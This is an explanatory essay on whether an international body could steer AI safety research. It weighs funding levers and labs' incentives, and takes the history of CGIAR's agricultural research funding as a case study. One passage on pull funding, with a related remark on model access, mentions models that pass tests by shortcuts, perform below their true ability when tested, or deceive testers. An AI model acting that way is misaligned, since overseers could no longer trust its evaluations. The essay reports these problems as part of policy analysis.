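# Could an international body steer AI research toward safety, rather than only restrict it?

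## What would it mean to steer AI research rather than restrict it?

Steering AI research means changing which research gets done without forbidding other research. An international body could try to do this by setting an agenda, paying for work, or supplying computing power and access to models. Most proposed international institutions for governing AI would instead restrict developers, by telling them what they may not build or how large a model they may train without permission.

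A travel agency's AI chatbot might confidently give a customer wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking. A researcher who works out how to train the chatbot's model to reply "I don't know" when it can't answer reliably is doing alignment research, which is work on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. A colleague who trains the same model to plan and book a three-week trip without human help is doing capability research, which makes AI systems more powerful, whatever its effect on safety. AI safety research includes alignment, but also other work, such as finding ways to stop criminals from misusing a model that follows instructions well.

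Both researchers need compute, the computing power needed to train, run and study AI models. The chatbot uses a little each time a customer types a question, while training the model behind it may have used thousands of chips for months. The agency almost certainly did not train the model itself. It rents the model from a frontier lab, a company that develops the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

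A research body that sets priorities with other people's money risks capture, in which those priorities bend toward the interests of a donor, a company or the researchers on its payroll. Agreeing to fund "alignment" doesn't remove this risk, because the word can cover different goals. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) points out that the intentions a system should follow may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, so two donors who both support alignment can want quite different research.

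### Two ways to change what developers do

Restriction takes several forms. Licensing requires developers to get permission before training or releasing a model. A compute cap limits the size of any training run. A pause stops a class of work for a time. In 2023, for example, the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, asked labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Inspections check whether developers follow the other rules. All of these rule out or discourage some choice, so they depend on someone detecting and punishing violations.

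Steering requires no enforcement, but participation is voluntary, so a lab can ignore it and continue capability research at full speed. An international body that steers research can therefore increase the amount of safety work, but it has little power to reduce the amount of dangerous work, except by hiring away the people who do it.

An international body could both steer and restrict AI research. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, reports on a meeting in Venice at which Chinese and Western AI scientists asked for model registration, audits and red lines that no system may cross. Their statement also calls for global funds for safety and verification research, which should eventually grow to a third of what the world spends on AI research and development. Some measures combine steering and restriction. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*,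 discusses a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for minimum shares of a lab's compute that must go to safety research and to customers. This rule is meant to steer research, but somebody would have to inspect the labs to enforce it.

### The levers

The least demanding way to steer research is a shared agenda, a published list of the problems that experts think most deserve work. Singapore convened a meeting in May 2026 to draw one up, and Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) set out the result in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They argue that competitors give up little or nothing by agreeing on where research effort should go. That seems right for a list. An agenda can show a doctoral student or a foundation which problems others consider urgent, but it cannot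 fund the work or make a company use the findings. Casper and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that the science on AI-generated sexual abuse imagery of children is already comparatively mature. The main obstacles there are limited adoption, a lack of common standards and the ease with which users can remove safeguards.

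Grants fund work on the list. They are push funding, meaning the funder pays in advance and bears the risk that nothing comes of it. This suits exploratory work, where nobody can specify beforehand what success would look like. Grants most influence the people who depend on them, chiefly academics and researchers at non-profits. A frontier lab with billions of dollars in revenue has little reason to change its research for one. A grant's influence also depends on its additionality, the share of its apparent effect that would not have happened without it. If a university group would have done the same project anyway, the grant did not change the direction of its research.

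Compute is a separate lever from funding because money alone does not always make an experiment possible. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a state-of-the-art model at hundreds of millions of dollars, growing about 3.5-fold each year since 2020, and conclude that independent scientists cannot afford to replicate such work. A body that handed out compute could let outsiders run studies they cannot run now. Shifting compute inside the labs is harder. Gan models a lab that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and paying customers, with starting shares of 50, 5 and 45 percent, so more for safety means less for one of the others. An outsider can count chips, and a cloud provider can see whether a job trains a model or runs one. Telling safety research from capability research is more difficult, partly because the same experiment can serve both. A body that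 gives out compute can therefore decide who runs large experiments, but it has less control over whether the results advance safety or capability.

An international body could also negotiate access to companies' models for scientists it has vetted. The leading companies have internal systems that are more capable than anything they sell, and a scientist who wants to know whether such a system deceives its testers has to study that system or something very like it. Access would therefore change which questions outsiders can study. But companies can refuse or withdraw it, and a body with nothing to offer in return would have to accept their terms, which is one way they could begin to capture it.

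Prizes and purchase commitments are forms of pull funding, in which a body promises to pay for a result once it exists. The body doesn't have to guess who will succeed, and a company that would never apply for a grant may still compete. But it is hard to define what counts as a result. A clinical trial can show fairly well whether a vaccine protects people, but tests of AI models are less reliable. Bengio and colleagues describe tests that models can pass by taking shortcuts, scores that fail to predict behaviour in real use, and models that perform below their true ability when tested. A prize based on tests like these would reward models for passing, whether or not they were safe. Pull funding looks better suited to narrow, checkable problems than to determining whether a very capable system has the goals its developers intended.

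An international body could also employ researchers itself. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) sketches an "AI Safety Project", modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, that would give leading researchers compute and access to advanced models. Such a centre could work on a slow problem for ten years, which grant and product cycles don't encourage. It would still need AI labs' permission to study their models, and its best recruits might come from the labs' own safety teams, which would weaken those teams.

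### Would companies do enough on their own?

An international body can add something only if labs lack good reason to pay for all the safety research worth doing. The main argument that they do lack it is that safety research can be a global public good. Such a good, like published knowledge, can be used by every country without being used up, and nobody can easily keep others from using it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as examples, and contrasts them with ocean fish, which run out, and satellite networks, whose owners can shut people out. A published method for catching deceptive AI models is like a stable climate because every lab can use it, including labs that paid nothing.

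Suppose the method costs $10 million to develop and would save each of five labs $4 million. Together they would gain $20 million, twice the cost, but no lab would pay for it alone, and each does best if another lab goes first. If one lab developed the method and kept it secret, the method would no longer be a public good, but the other four labs and all their users would go without it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies the same reasoning to exploratory safety research, where the costs come up front and the results spill over to others, and concludes that public grants remain essential. The paper presents the shortage of such research as a strong suspicion rather than something it has measured.

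Racing further weakens labs' incentive to make AI safe. A lab that delays a model for three more months of testing bears the whole cost in lost sales, while much of the benefit of avoiding an accident goes to other people. OpenAI said in 2019 that every company might prefer to compete with safe systems, but many believe they cannot because a rival might reach the market first. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, argued that such pressure could lead companies to underinvest in safety.

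Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, gave the argument a simple form in a lecture, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026). The probability of extinction, call it P, depends on the stock of potentially dangerous capability, A, and the stock of defensive capacity, D:

P = P(A, D), with ∂P/∂A > 0 and ∂P/∂D < 0.

More capability raises the risk and more defence lowers it. Companies and states have strong reasons to add capability, since it brings profit or strategic advantage. Their reasons to add defence are weaker, because much of the benefit goes to rivals and to people not yet born. If Leigh is right, part of the problem is the mix of innovation, which steering could change.

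This can't be the whole story, because companies do spend money on safety. A model that gives false legal advice is a bad product. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a single provider that sells access to an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies. The firms, and not the provider, pay when the model makes mistakes. Each firm's cost per unit of output is

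c = a + b / n^β,

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the penalty for imperfect training, n is the effective amount of safety training data, and β measures how quickly the model learns from it. With β at one half, for instance, a firm has to quadruple the data to halve the avoidable cost. The provider moves first and chooses how much to invest in safety. It then bargains with each firm over the access fee, after which the firms choose their own extra safety training and compete for customers.

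In this economic model, the provider, which trains the underlying AI model, loses no reputation from accidents. It still has a reason to invest in safety, because firms will pay a higher fee for a safer model. Competition generally pushes the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider, however, may spend too little, because bargaining leaves it with only part of the value its investment creates. This shortfall can arise even in a setting quite favourable to the market.

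Tsoy's model also covers only lower-impact errors, not catastrophes. Customers notice false advice about a cancelled booking, but they have less reason to pay for protection against harms to other people. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a system that produces fake intimate images, where the victim is usually not the buyer. Customers also cannot easily reward a lab for preventing a disaster that has never happened. An international body that paid for chatbot reliability would probably be funding work that the labs would do anyway. It would have a much stronger case for funding work on failures that paying customers do not experience.

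### Speeding up the right things first

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the general idea behind steering its usual name, differential technological development. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, argues that preventing the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible, at least in a world of many independent powers with limited surveillance. An imperfect ban may be enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but not for a technology where a single breach could be fatal. People can, however, influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom's advice is to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", above all those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biology that means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while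 delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

One may doubt the premise, since laws and public opinion can shrink a technology's commercial potential. A more practical difficulty is that someone has to sort helpful technologies from dangerous ones correctly. In the same passage, Bostrom lists superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies especially worth promoting, arguing that it could help with other risks and that humanity will have to face its dangers at some point anyway. Many people who now worry about AI would rank it as the most dangerous technology.

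In January 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill applied the principle to international AI projects in a note for Forethought, *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*. MacAskill observes that existing proposals usually require all frontier development above a compute threshold to happen inside the international project. That would block the most helpful systems along with the most dangerous. MacAskill would instead give the project a monopoly only over training runs that exceed the threshold and aim to automate AI research and chip design, or to produce other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens.

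Automated AI research heads the list because MacAskill expects progress to become extremely fast once AI systems can do all the work of improving AI systems. Society would then have little time to respond, and a small lead over rivals could become decisive. Since only a handful of companies can afford training runs above the threshold, MacAskill thinks close oversight is feasible, with regular audits during training or supervisors from the project working inside the company.

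The other half of the plan is the steering itself. Governments would speed up AI for forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation, brokering agreements and rapid education. They would offer grants, prizes and advance market commitments, or build the systems themselves. Companies could still do profitable cutting-edge work, so MacAskill expects them to object less than they would to a blanket ban. Countries outside the project would get many of the benefits and have less reason to race.

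MacAskill presents the note as work in progress that he does not plan to take further, and it has gaps. He concedes that a third party might retrain a permitted model into a prohibited one. AI research is also hard to define, and the definition may cover some safety work. Casper and colleagues report that developers already use AI systems to automate major parts of safety and oversight. The capabilities that MacAskill wants to speed up would help people cope with powerful AI, whereas alignment research tries to make AI do what its developers intend. The same levers could fund either, so a steering body would have to choose how much to spend on each.

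Agriculture and global health have international bodies with long records of making such choices, but AI does not. For decades, governments and foundations have jointly funded crop varieties and medicines that companies had little reason to develop. They have used shared agendas, grants, purchase commitments and their own research centres. The records in both fields show what these methods achieved and how donors, companies and staff distorted the priorities.

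## How did the world's agricultural research network choose and fund its priorities?

CGIAR, originally the Consultative Group on International Agricultural Research, is a network of research centres that develop better crops and farming methods for poor countries. Governments, foundations and development banks fund it. In its first two decades, it did much of what a steering body for AI would have to do. It persuaded independent donors to pay for an agenda that scientists had drawn up, though it could not forbid any research.

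### From four centres to a network

In 1943 the Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, started a crop programme in Mexico. Its scientists, including the plant breeder Norman Borlaug, used genes from Japan to produce short-stemmed wheat, which can carry heavy heads of grain without falling over. They had a short variety by 1955, farmers received improved seed in the early 1960s, and by 1969 Mexico was growing all the wheat it needed. Rockefeller wanted to repeat this with rice in Asia but could not afford to alone. The Ford Foundation offered to pay for the buildings, and in 1960 the two opened the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines. The Mexican programme became a similar centre for wheat and maize in 1966, and the foundations set up two more, in Nigeria and Colombia, in 1967.

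The centres soon needed more money than the foundations were giving them. Each foundation gave $3 million a year, while the four centres needed $10 million in 1971 and expected to need $16 million by 1975. According to *The CGIAR at 40*, the official history by former staff member Selçuk Özgediz, World Bank president Robert McNamara proposed in 1969 that the Bank and two United Nations agencies raise the money from governments. The founders argued over whether donors should pool their money. They settled on a "consultative group" because it sounded less binding than a "consortium". At the first meeting, in May 1971, 17 governments and organisations said they were ready to join.

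*The CGIAR at 31* (2003), an evaluation by the World Bank's own evaluation department, lists six founding principles. Donor sovereignty meant that each donor decided how much to give and to whom. Centre autonomy gave every centre its own board, staff and legal identity. Members decided by consensus, so in practice any of them could block a decision. They took independent technical advice from scientists who served as individuals rather than as government delegates. The group itself was informal, with no charter or legal existence. Finally, it was supposed to be politically neutral. Neutrality is the most doubtful of the six, since all the early donors came from rich countries and historians have tied the work to the Cold War aim of calming rural unrest.

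Letting seventeen donors each fund what they like is, in theory, a poor way to set priorities, because they will probably overfund popular crops and neglect the rest. CGIAR's two remedies were a committee with enough standing that donors listened to it and one donor willing to pay for whatever the others left out.

### How a priority became money

Most donor officials were not scientists, so they needed the Technical Advisory Committee (TAC) to tell them which proposals were worth funding. Its first chair was John Crawford, an Australian economist who had been advising McNamara. Half of its members came from developing countries.

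At its first meeting, TAC reviewed the international research that France, Britain, the United States and others were already running and listed the gaps, such as work on millet and sorghum, animal disease in tropical Africa, and potatoes in Latin America. It then asked experts to study the candidates. TAC was not easily persuaded. Between 1971 and 1976 it considered fisheries eleven times, vegetables nine times and the water buffalo seven times. In 1973 donors endorsed a strategy paper that gave top priority to cereals, food legumes and starchy crops, followed by cattle and other grazing animals. When TAC backed a new centre and the donors agreed, the donors asked one of their members to set it up, as the Ford Foundation did for a dryland crops institute in India.

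Each year, existing centres submitted a programme and a budget, TAC recommended how to divide the money among centres, programmes and activities, and the donors discussed its recommendations. Outside panels also reviewed each centre's work about every five years. This process gave each centre an approved budget, but no donor had to fund it. Donors pledged money to the centres they preferred. The World Bank, as "donor of last resort", then paid each centre whatever the others had left unfunded in its approved programme. CGIAR called this money its balancing facility.

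An example with invented numbers shows why the order mattered. Suppose TAC wants $100 million split among three centres, and the other donors, who prefer rice to livestock, pledge $85 million.

| Centre | TAC's plan | Other donors' pledges | World Bank's top-up | Final budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | 40 | 38 | 2 | 40 |
| Cassava | 30 | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Livestock | 30 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 85 | 15 | 100 |

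Without the Bank's money, rice would receive 45 percent of the funding and livestock 24 percent. With it, rice receives 40 percent and livestock 30 percent, as TAC recommended, although the Bank supplies only 15 percent of the total. If the Bank instead divided its $15 million in proportion to the other pledges, the shares would stay at 45 and 24 percent.

The top-up also blunts later attempts to tilt the budget. If a government moves $2 million from livestock to rice, the Bank moves $2 million the other way and every centre finishes where it was. In general, if P is a centre's planned budget and D is what other donors pledge to it, the Bank pays

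B = max(0, P − D).

This works only while the Bank has enough money to cover every gap, because it cannot take money away from a centre that has more than planned. Suppose the government moves $5 million to rice instead. Rice now has $43 million, $3 million more than planned, while cassava and livestock together are short by $18 million. The Bank has only $15 million, so $3 million of the plan goes unfunded. Filling gaps can therefore correct mild disagreement among donors, but not a strong shared preference for one centre.

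The real top-ups were of a similar size. *The Payoff to Investing in CGIAR Research* (Alston, Pardey and Rao, 2020) puts the World Bank's share of CGIAR funding at about 5 percent in 1972 and 12 percent in 1990. It also estimates that about three-quarters of the money was unrestricted until the early 1980s, meaning that donors did not tie it to particular projects. The lack of restrictions mattered at least as much as the top-ups, because a government could choose to fund the rice centre but could not choose which experiments it ran.

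McCalla (2014), in *CGIAR Reform—Why So Difficult?*, considers this one of the founders' best ideas. It drew aid money into long-term research, but "kept aid professionals from setting research agendas and hiring scientists". McCalla once chaired TAC, and may be inclined to favor an arrangement that gave it so much influence. But the World Bank's evaluators, who criticized much else, also concluded that TAC had historically played a powerful role in allocating resources.

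Even then, TAC could guide money toward its priorities but could not stop donors from pursuing others. Donors repeatedly refused to hand decisions to a smaller group. When CGIAR's members hesitated over a proposed food policy institute in the 1970s, three of them founded it anyway, and CGIAR began funding it in 1980.

The gap-filling also depended on a growing budget. In 1981 the centres' initial budgets came to $156 million, while donors looked likely to pledge less than $138 million. The donors could not even agree on a temporary committee to allocate the cuts, so they left the decision to TAC. By 1985, according to McCalla, the gap between requests and pledges was regularly larger than the Bank's money could cover.

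The Bank's top-ups may also have discouraged centres from raising funds, a possibility three staff members raised in the CGIAR Secretariat's *Resource Allocation in the CGIAR* (1993). In the example above, suppose the livestock centre's director spends a year persuading a new donor to give $1 million. The Bank's top-up would fall by $1 million, leaving the centre no better off, although the Bank could use that money to help another centre.

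### What the research achieved

Farmers took up the new seed quickly. By 1978 they had planted high-yielding varieties on more than a third of the developing world's wheat and rice land, about 55 million hectares. The most recent large estimate comes from a 2024 study in *World Development* by the economists Keith Fuglie and Ruben Echeverria, covering 1961 to 2020. They found that crop technologies related to CGIAR had spread to 221 million hectares and were worth $47 billion a year in economic welfare, roughly the value of cheaper food to consumers and cheaper production to farmers. The trade magazine Seed World reports that this annual benefit grew by about $600 million a year during the 2010s.

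Some of the centres' most famous successes came before CGIAR existed. Pakistan's wheat harvest rose by about 80 percent between 1966 and 1971, when the Ford and Rockefeller Foundations were still paying for the centres. This is good evidence that the centres' science worked, but not that TAC or the World Bank's top-ups did.

To value a new variety, economists have to estimate what farmers would have harvested without it. In another invented case, farmers plant a new maize on a million hectares and harvest 2.4 tonnes from each, while neighbours with an older variety harvest 2.0. At $200 a tonne, the extra grain is worth $80 million a year. But if the farmers who bought the new seed also bought more fertiliser, and half of the gain came from that, the variety added only $40 million a year. If a CGIAR centre supplied one parent plant and a national institute did the rest of the breeding, CGIAR's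 share might be $20 million a year. And if the institute would have released an equally good variety five years later without help, CGIAR should get credit for only five years of that share.

Each of these steps takes judgement, and the choices made at just one of them can change the answer considerably. *Impact of CGIAR maize germplasm in Sub-Saharan Africa* uses statistical models to estimate how much CGIAR-related varieties raise yields, giving 24 percent in its cautious scenario and 35 percent in its more generous one. For comparison, it cites other work on drought-tolerant maize with estimates of 15 and 33 percent.

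Supporters of the network often quote a return of ten dollars for every dollar spent. *Driving Strategic Investments in International Agricultural Research* (Fowler and Coffey, 2026) gives this as the return on crop breeding. The figure comes from Alston and colleagues, who estimated it for CGIAR's research as a whole, although most of their evidence concerns staple crops. They gathered 203 usable estimates from 78 earlier studies and restated them with the same discount rate of 5 percent a year, which gives distant benefits less weight than immediate ones. The median return was about 10 to 1, but a few studies reported very high returns, which raised the mean to around 25 to 1.

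Evaluations can overstate the returns to research if they cover only the successes, so Alston and colleagues compared the benefits of CGIAR's successes with the cost of all its work. They took nine evaluations of very successful crop varieties, with total benefits of $1,783 billion, and credited CGIAR with only a quarter of that. This was still about 7.5 times the $59.7 billion that CGIAR and its precursor centres spent from 1960 to 2010, including on failures. As a further check, they assumed that half of all growth in farm productivity in developing countries came from public research, which gave a benefit-cost ratio of around 10 to 1 for CGIAR and national programmes combined.

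They are less comfortable with how studies divide the credit. Many studies split it equally between CGIAR and national programmes, although the national programmes outspend CGIAR by 15 to 1. They write that studies also commonly give CGIAR a large share of the credit for any variety with CGIAR ancestry. A study that does this and also gives CGIAR full credit for its own releases, regardless of who bred the parents, applies two incompatible rules, both in CGIAR's favour. They suspect that the literature as a whole overstates returns, but cannot say by how much. They add that research agencies want such evaluations most when their funding is under threat. Their own study had an interested sponsor, the Supporters of Agricultural Research Foundation, which calls itself an advocacy organisation in the foreword to the short version, *The Magic of CGIAR Research*.

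Even if all this had inflated the ratio fivefold, the research would have returned two dollars for each dollar spent, so it was very probably worth paying for. But these returns do not show that CGIAR's way of choosing priorities deserves the credit. Alston and colleagues also found a median return of about 10 to 1 for developing countries' own public agricultural research, and national programmes had no TAC and no donor of last resort. Their figures also do not compare TAC's choices with what the same donors would have funded without it. The case for the mechanism rests on the history of how budgets were set, which is suggestive but does not measure the mechanism's effect.

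### Costs that the returns leave out

The spread of the new wheat and rice across Asia, known as the Green Revolution, changed how people farmed as well as what they planted. The new varieties did best with fertiliser and reliable water. Critics have argued since the 1970s that this favoured farmers who could afford both. The World Bank's evaluators accept that the change in farming systems put pressure on soils and water. Some farmers also lost out when good harvests lowered prices. Those with the new seed could still gain because each tonne cost less to grow, but those with the old seed earned less. CGIAR's *New report*, its summary of Fuglie and Echeverria's findings, acknowledges that farmers who were unable or unwilling to adopt the technologies may have lost income.

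Defenders reply that higher yields save land. *Adoption of improved crop varieties limited biodiversity losses, terrestrial carbon emissions* tests this claim by modelling the years 1961 to 2015 with and without crop varieties bred from CGIAR material. In the model, those varieties prevented 9.7 million hectares of additional cropland and 2.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in emissions from land-use change. This benefit is real but modest compared with the 221 million hectares on which farmers have adopted CGIAR-related technologies. It also answers only part of the criticism, because sparing a forest in one country does not help a depleted aquifer in another.

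Alston and colleagues measured economic benefits and did not try to document other effects, so their 10 to 1 ratio does not show how much to subtract for damaged soil and water. TAC widened the agenda during the 1970s from seeds alone to include soil, water and pests. But a committee that ranks research by how much food it will produce is likely to notice damage to soil and water late.

### Conditions that helped

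CGIAR's early donors knew what result they were paying for. The rice institute's first director, Robert Chandler, told a staff seminar, "The purpose of this institute is not to do good science!" He said its purpose was to raise rice yields in Asia, which might require good science. Because anyone could check whether yields had risen, it was easier for TAC to compare proposals and for aid officials to defend the spending at home. AI alignment has no measure as simple as tonnes per hectare, so a committee ranking alignment projects would have to rely much more on its members' judgement.

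A clear measure can also pull research toward whatever it measures. McCalla recalls that the centres in Nigeria and Colombia began with promising work on whole farming systems, including how to manage cleared tropical soils and combine crops with livestock. The early successes in wheat and rice made donors want more crop breeding, and the two centres dropped the systems work. This happened in CGIAR's first years, when independent scientific advice was at its strongest.

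Free sharing let CGIAR reach many countries on a small budget. A centre could send improved seed to a national institute, which released it directly or crossed it with local plants. *Fifty years of a public cassava breeding program* calls such material a classic international public good, because one centre's breeding work benefits many regions and countries. Alston and colleagues estimate that in 1971 CGIAR accounted for only about half a percent of the world's public spending on agricultural research. It did not need to redirect the rest, because it gave national breeders better material that they had their own reasons to use.

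Sharing also helped the donors. Alston and colleagues cite earlier work finding that American farmers gained enough from CGIAR-bred wheat and rice to cover the cost of the entire network. Australian farmers also gained from its wheat. Rich countries could therefore support the centres partly out of self-interest, without having to own what the centres produced.

Companies did little agricultural research in the places where CGIAR worked. Even in 1980, private firms did only 8.5 percent of agricultural research in low-income countries, compared with 32 percent worldwide. Poor farmers bought little seed or machinery, so breeding crops for them brought little profit. CGIAR's centres did not have to compete with industry for researchers or ask a company's permission to study its best varieties. An AI body would be in nearly the opposite position, because frontier labs already have most of the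 compute, models and leading researchers.

CGIAR also began with proven research and a few donors who wanted more of it. Two of its four original centres had already produced crop varieties that farmers were planting across Asia and Latin America, so TAC did not have to persuade anyone that this kind of research could succeed. In 1972 the Ford Foundation, the Rockefeller Foundation and the United States government together supplied 65 percent of the money, and the ten largest donors supplied 91 percent. Because there were so few donors and they shared a goal, TAC's advice and a small amount of top-up funding were enough to keep the budget close to a common plan. This arrangement weakened once more donors joined with their own aims.

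## How did donors come to override the agricultural network's priorities?

Donors came to override CGIAR's priorities by tying more and more of their gifts to projects they chose. In the mid-1990s, the World Bank stopped using its own money to offset those choices. Reformers have tried ever since to bring donors' money back under a common plan, with little success.

### From filling gaps to matching gifts

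In the early 1990s CGIAR grew from 13 centres to 18, adding forestry, fisheries and irrigation. Its chair expected the new subjects to attract new money. According to McCalla, the money did not come, and TAC, CGIAR's scientific advisory committee, drafted a plan for shrinking the network. One option would have ended support for three centres, and another would have merged the 18 into 10. A new chair persuaded the donors to shelve the draft and invited ministers to a fundraising meeting in Lucerne, Switzerland, in early 1995.

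For Lucerne, the Bank offered an extra $20 million if other donors put up twice as much in new core money, meaning money for the centres' main programmes. Donors met the target partly because CGIAR now let them count as core some of the money they had long spent on "special projects" outside the core programme. A government already spending $2 million on a special project could release $1 million from the Bank without giving anything new. The relabelled projects also entered the core programme without TAC's review.

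The Bank also changed how it used its regular contribution. After the funding crisis of 1993–94, it stopped filling the gaps in TAC's plan and began to match other donors' gifts, whatever those gifts were for. McCalla recalls the Bank's argument that it had been supporting "the dogs" of the system, the centres that nobody else fully wanted. The worry was fair, since some centres may lack donors because their science is poor, and filling every gap supports them anyway. But others may lack donors because their science matters mainly to people with no influence over donors. TAC's outside reviews existed to distinguish the two, whereas matching leaves both kinds of centre short of money.

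CGIAR also widened its "agreed agenda", the list of work it counted as its own. The list had covered the core programme, which was largely research that many countries could use. CGIAR added projects that donors wanted but TAC had ranked lower, most of them closer to local development than to research. The change gave centres a reason to seek more money and gave donors more of what they asked for.

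In the invented example of the rice, cassava and livestock centres, the Bank used part of its $15 million to raise the livestock centre's budget from the $20 million donors had pledged to the $30 million TAC wanted. Suppose the Bank must instead use the $15 million to match all pledges at an equal rate, and donors pledge a further $10 million for projects that TAC had left out of its plan. Pledges now total $95 million, so the Bank adds about 16 cents to each dollar pledged. The livestock centre gets $3.2 million from the Bank, for a total of $23.2 million, while the projects outside TAC's plan get $1.6 million from the Bank. A centre director who wants a bigger budget now does better by pleasing a donor than by persuading TAC.

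### How far the research shifted

In 2003, the World Bank's evaluators measured the change. Restricted funding had risen from 36 percent of the total in 1992 to 57 percent in 2001. Spending on research to raise farm productivity had fallen by 6.5 percent a year after inflation, or about 45 percent over the nine years. Spending on policy work and environmental protection had grown by 3.1 percent a year. Because total contributions were shrinking in real terms, the newer work grew partly at the expense of the older.

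The evaluators concluded that donors' preferences now largely determined where money went, whatever TAC advised, and that funding what each donor wants does not necessarily produce a global public good. The clearest case was CGIAR's seed collections, which were underfunded even though they held 600,000 samples that breeders everywhere could use. Every country had some use for the collections, but no single donor had much reason to make them its own project.

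Matching cannot explain the whole shift. Donors had already restricted more than a third of the money in 1992, before the Bank changed its rule, and most of the later rise came after 1998. The evaluators gave several other causes. The public in some donor countries had turned against crop breeding, which they associated with the harms of the Green Revolution. The 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro and the campaigns around it pushed aid ministries toward environmental work. Many poor countries' research institutes were badly underfunded, so donors asked CGIAR's centres to do local jobs that those institutes should have done. Keeping the old rule would not have removed these pressures, but the Bank's roughly $50 million a year could have offset some of them.

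The Bank's management accepted that restricted gifts had diverted some centres from their core research, but thought the claim that CGIAR had lost focus might be too sweeping. CGIAR had taken on natural resource management 12 to 15 years earlier, at the urging of several outside expert panels and with the support of its funders and the countries it served. McCalla's history partly supports this, since TAC itself revised its priorities around 1990 to give weight to fragile environments as well as food needs. The evaluators also thought CGIAR had been right to respond to the damage intensive farming did to soil and water.

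So a smaller share for crop breeding does not by itself show that donors had taken over. The relabelled projects are better evidence, because in those cases donors got work onto the official agenda that TAC had ranked low or never reviewed. A committee of the Bank's executive directors, who represent its member governments, pointed out that a donor's condition, such as more work on Africa, may be just what poor countries need. Conditions do harm when they are so narrow that nobody else can weigh the work against alternatives.

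### Why reform kept adding layers

The evaluators wanted the Bank to abandon matching, donors to give more of their money without restrictions, and a strong, independent science council to set priorities. CGIAR was already turning TAC into a science council, but one that would judge the quality of research and have little or no say over budgets. It had also begun "Challenge Programs", large projects across several centres meant to attract new donors. The first, on water and food, raised at least $25 million from a government that already supported CGIAR. Then that government's priorities changed, and the programme began competing with the centres for money they were already receiving.

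McCalla sees the same pattern in every reform from the 1980s to 2010. Somebody proposed merging or closing centres, a new chair arrived hoping to raise more money, and the donors put off these painful changes. Delay was easy because the centres were legally independent and nobody could order them to merge or close.

Donors could withhold money from a centre, but they found this slow and unpleasant. In 2004 they forced the closure of an institute in The Hague that supported national research services, after a dispute so bitter that McCalla thinks it made later restructuring harder. The rice and wheat centres, CGIAR's two most famous, explored a merger between 2003 and 2005. The wheat centre's board was in favour, but the rice centre's board turned it down after its membership changed. One donor then cut its core funding to both. McCalla would have rewarded both centres for the three joint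 programmes they agreed on, and he proposes giving centres more untied money the further they integrate.

Reformers could not change the centres, so they built new bodies above them. "Old structures never die," McCalla writes, "they are just added to." McCalla wrote this history as a consultant to the Gates Foundation, which was by then one of CGIAR's largest donors. The foundation chose not to publish it.

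### A common fund with three windows

By 2010 donors let CGIAR decide how to spend only about a third of its money. That year they created the CGIAR Fund, the most serious attempt to reverse the trend, and it began receiving money in 2011. CGIAR's *Brief history of the CGIAR Fund* (2016), by Jonathan Wadsworth, executive secretary of the Fund's governing council, explains what the designers intended and how donors changed the Fund.

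In the first design, donors would pay into a single fund, a council drawn from them would approve large research programmes, and all the donors would share the credit for all the results. Some donors objected that they could draw on their forestry or health budgets only if the money went to forestry or health research, so the designers added a second window, in which a donor could choose a programme. Others wanted to keep supporting particular centres for historical or political reasons, and the designers added a third window for them. The designers expected these donors to give the centres untied money for a few years and then move to the other windows.

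Window 3 became permanent instead. Donors used it for contracted projects governed by side agreements, much like the direct grants they were already making. Unlike those grants, Window 3 contributions also let donors sit on the Fund's council. Donors objected strongly when anyone suggested closing the window, and within four years it had become the largest.

| Where donors put their money in the Fund | 2011 | 2015 |
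|---|---|---|
| Window 1, for the whole network | 66% | 22% |
| Window 2, for a chosen programme | 18% | 22% |
| Window 3, for a chosen centre | 16% | 55% |

These figures exclude direct grants, which stayed at around $500 million a year. In 2015 Window 1 brought in roughly $120 million, about 12 percent of the network's total spending.

The Fund's rules had brought back the old practice of filling gaps. Each programme had an approved budget for Windows 1 and 2 together. The Fund used a programme's own Window 2 money first and then topped it up from Window 1, so each extra dollar in Window 2 freed a dollar of Window 1 money for programmes that donors had neglected. The livestock and fish programme got only 4 percent of its combined funding from Window 1, because its own donors had covered almost all of the budget through Window 2.

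Centres that had courted Window 2 donors argued that the Fund was punishing them for their success. Some donors complained that their gifts added nothing, since the Fund took away a dollar for each dollar they gave. They were right, and the rule was designed to do this. But a donor who cares about one programme has little reason to give under such a rule, and can avoid it by giving through Window 3 or directly.

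The Fund also had too little money to fill the gaps. Under their approved budgets, the programmes were to receive $1.7 billion from Windows 1 and 2 from 2011 to 2014, but they received $1.1 billion. Those budgets did not reflect a clear ranking of priorities. The council had approved programmes one at a time over about 18 months, so it never compared them all, and Wadsworth thinks the amounts reflected what each lead centre had received in the past. More money in Window 1 would have funded these budgets more fully, but it would not have improved how they were set.

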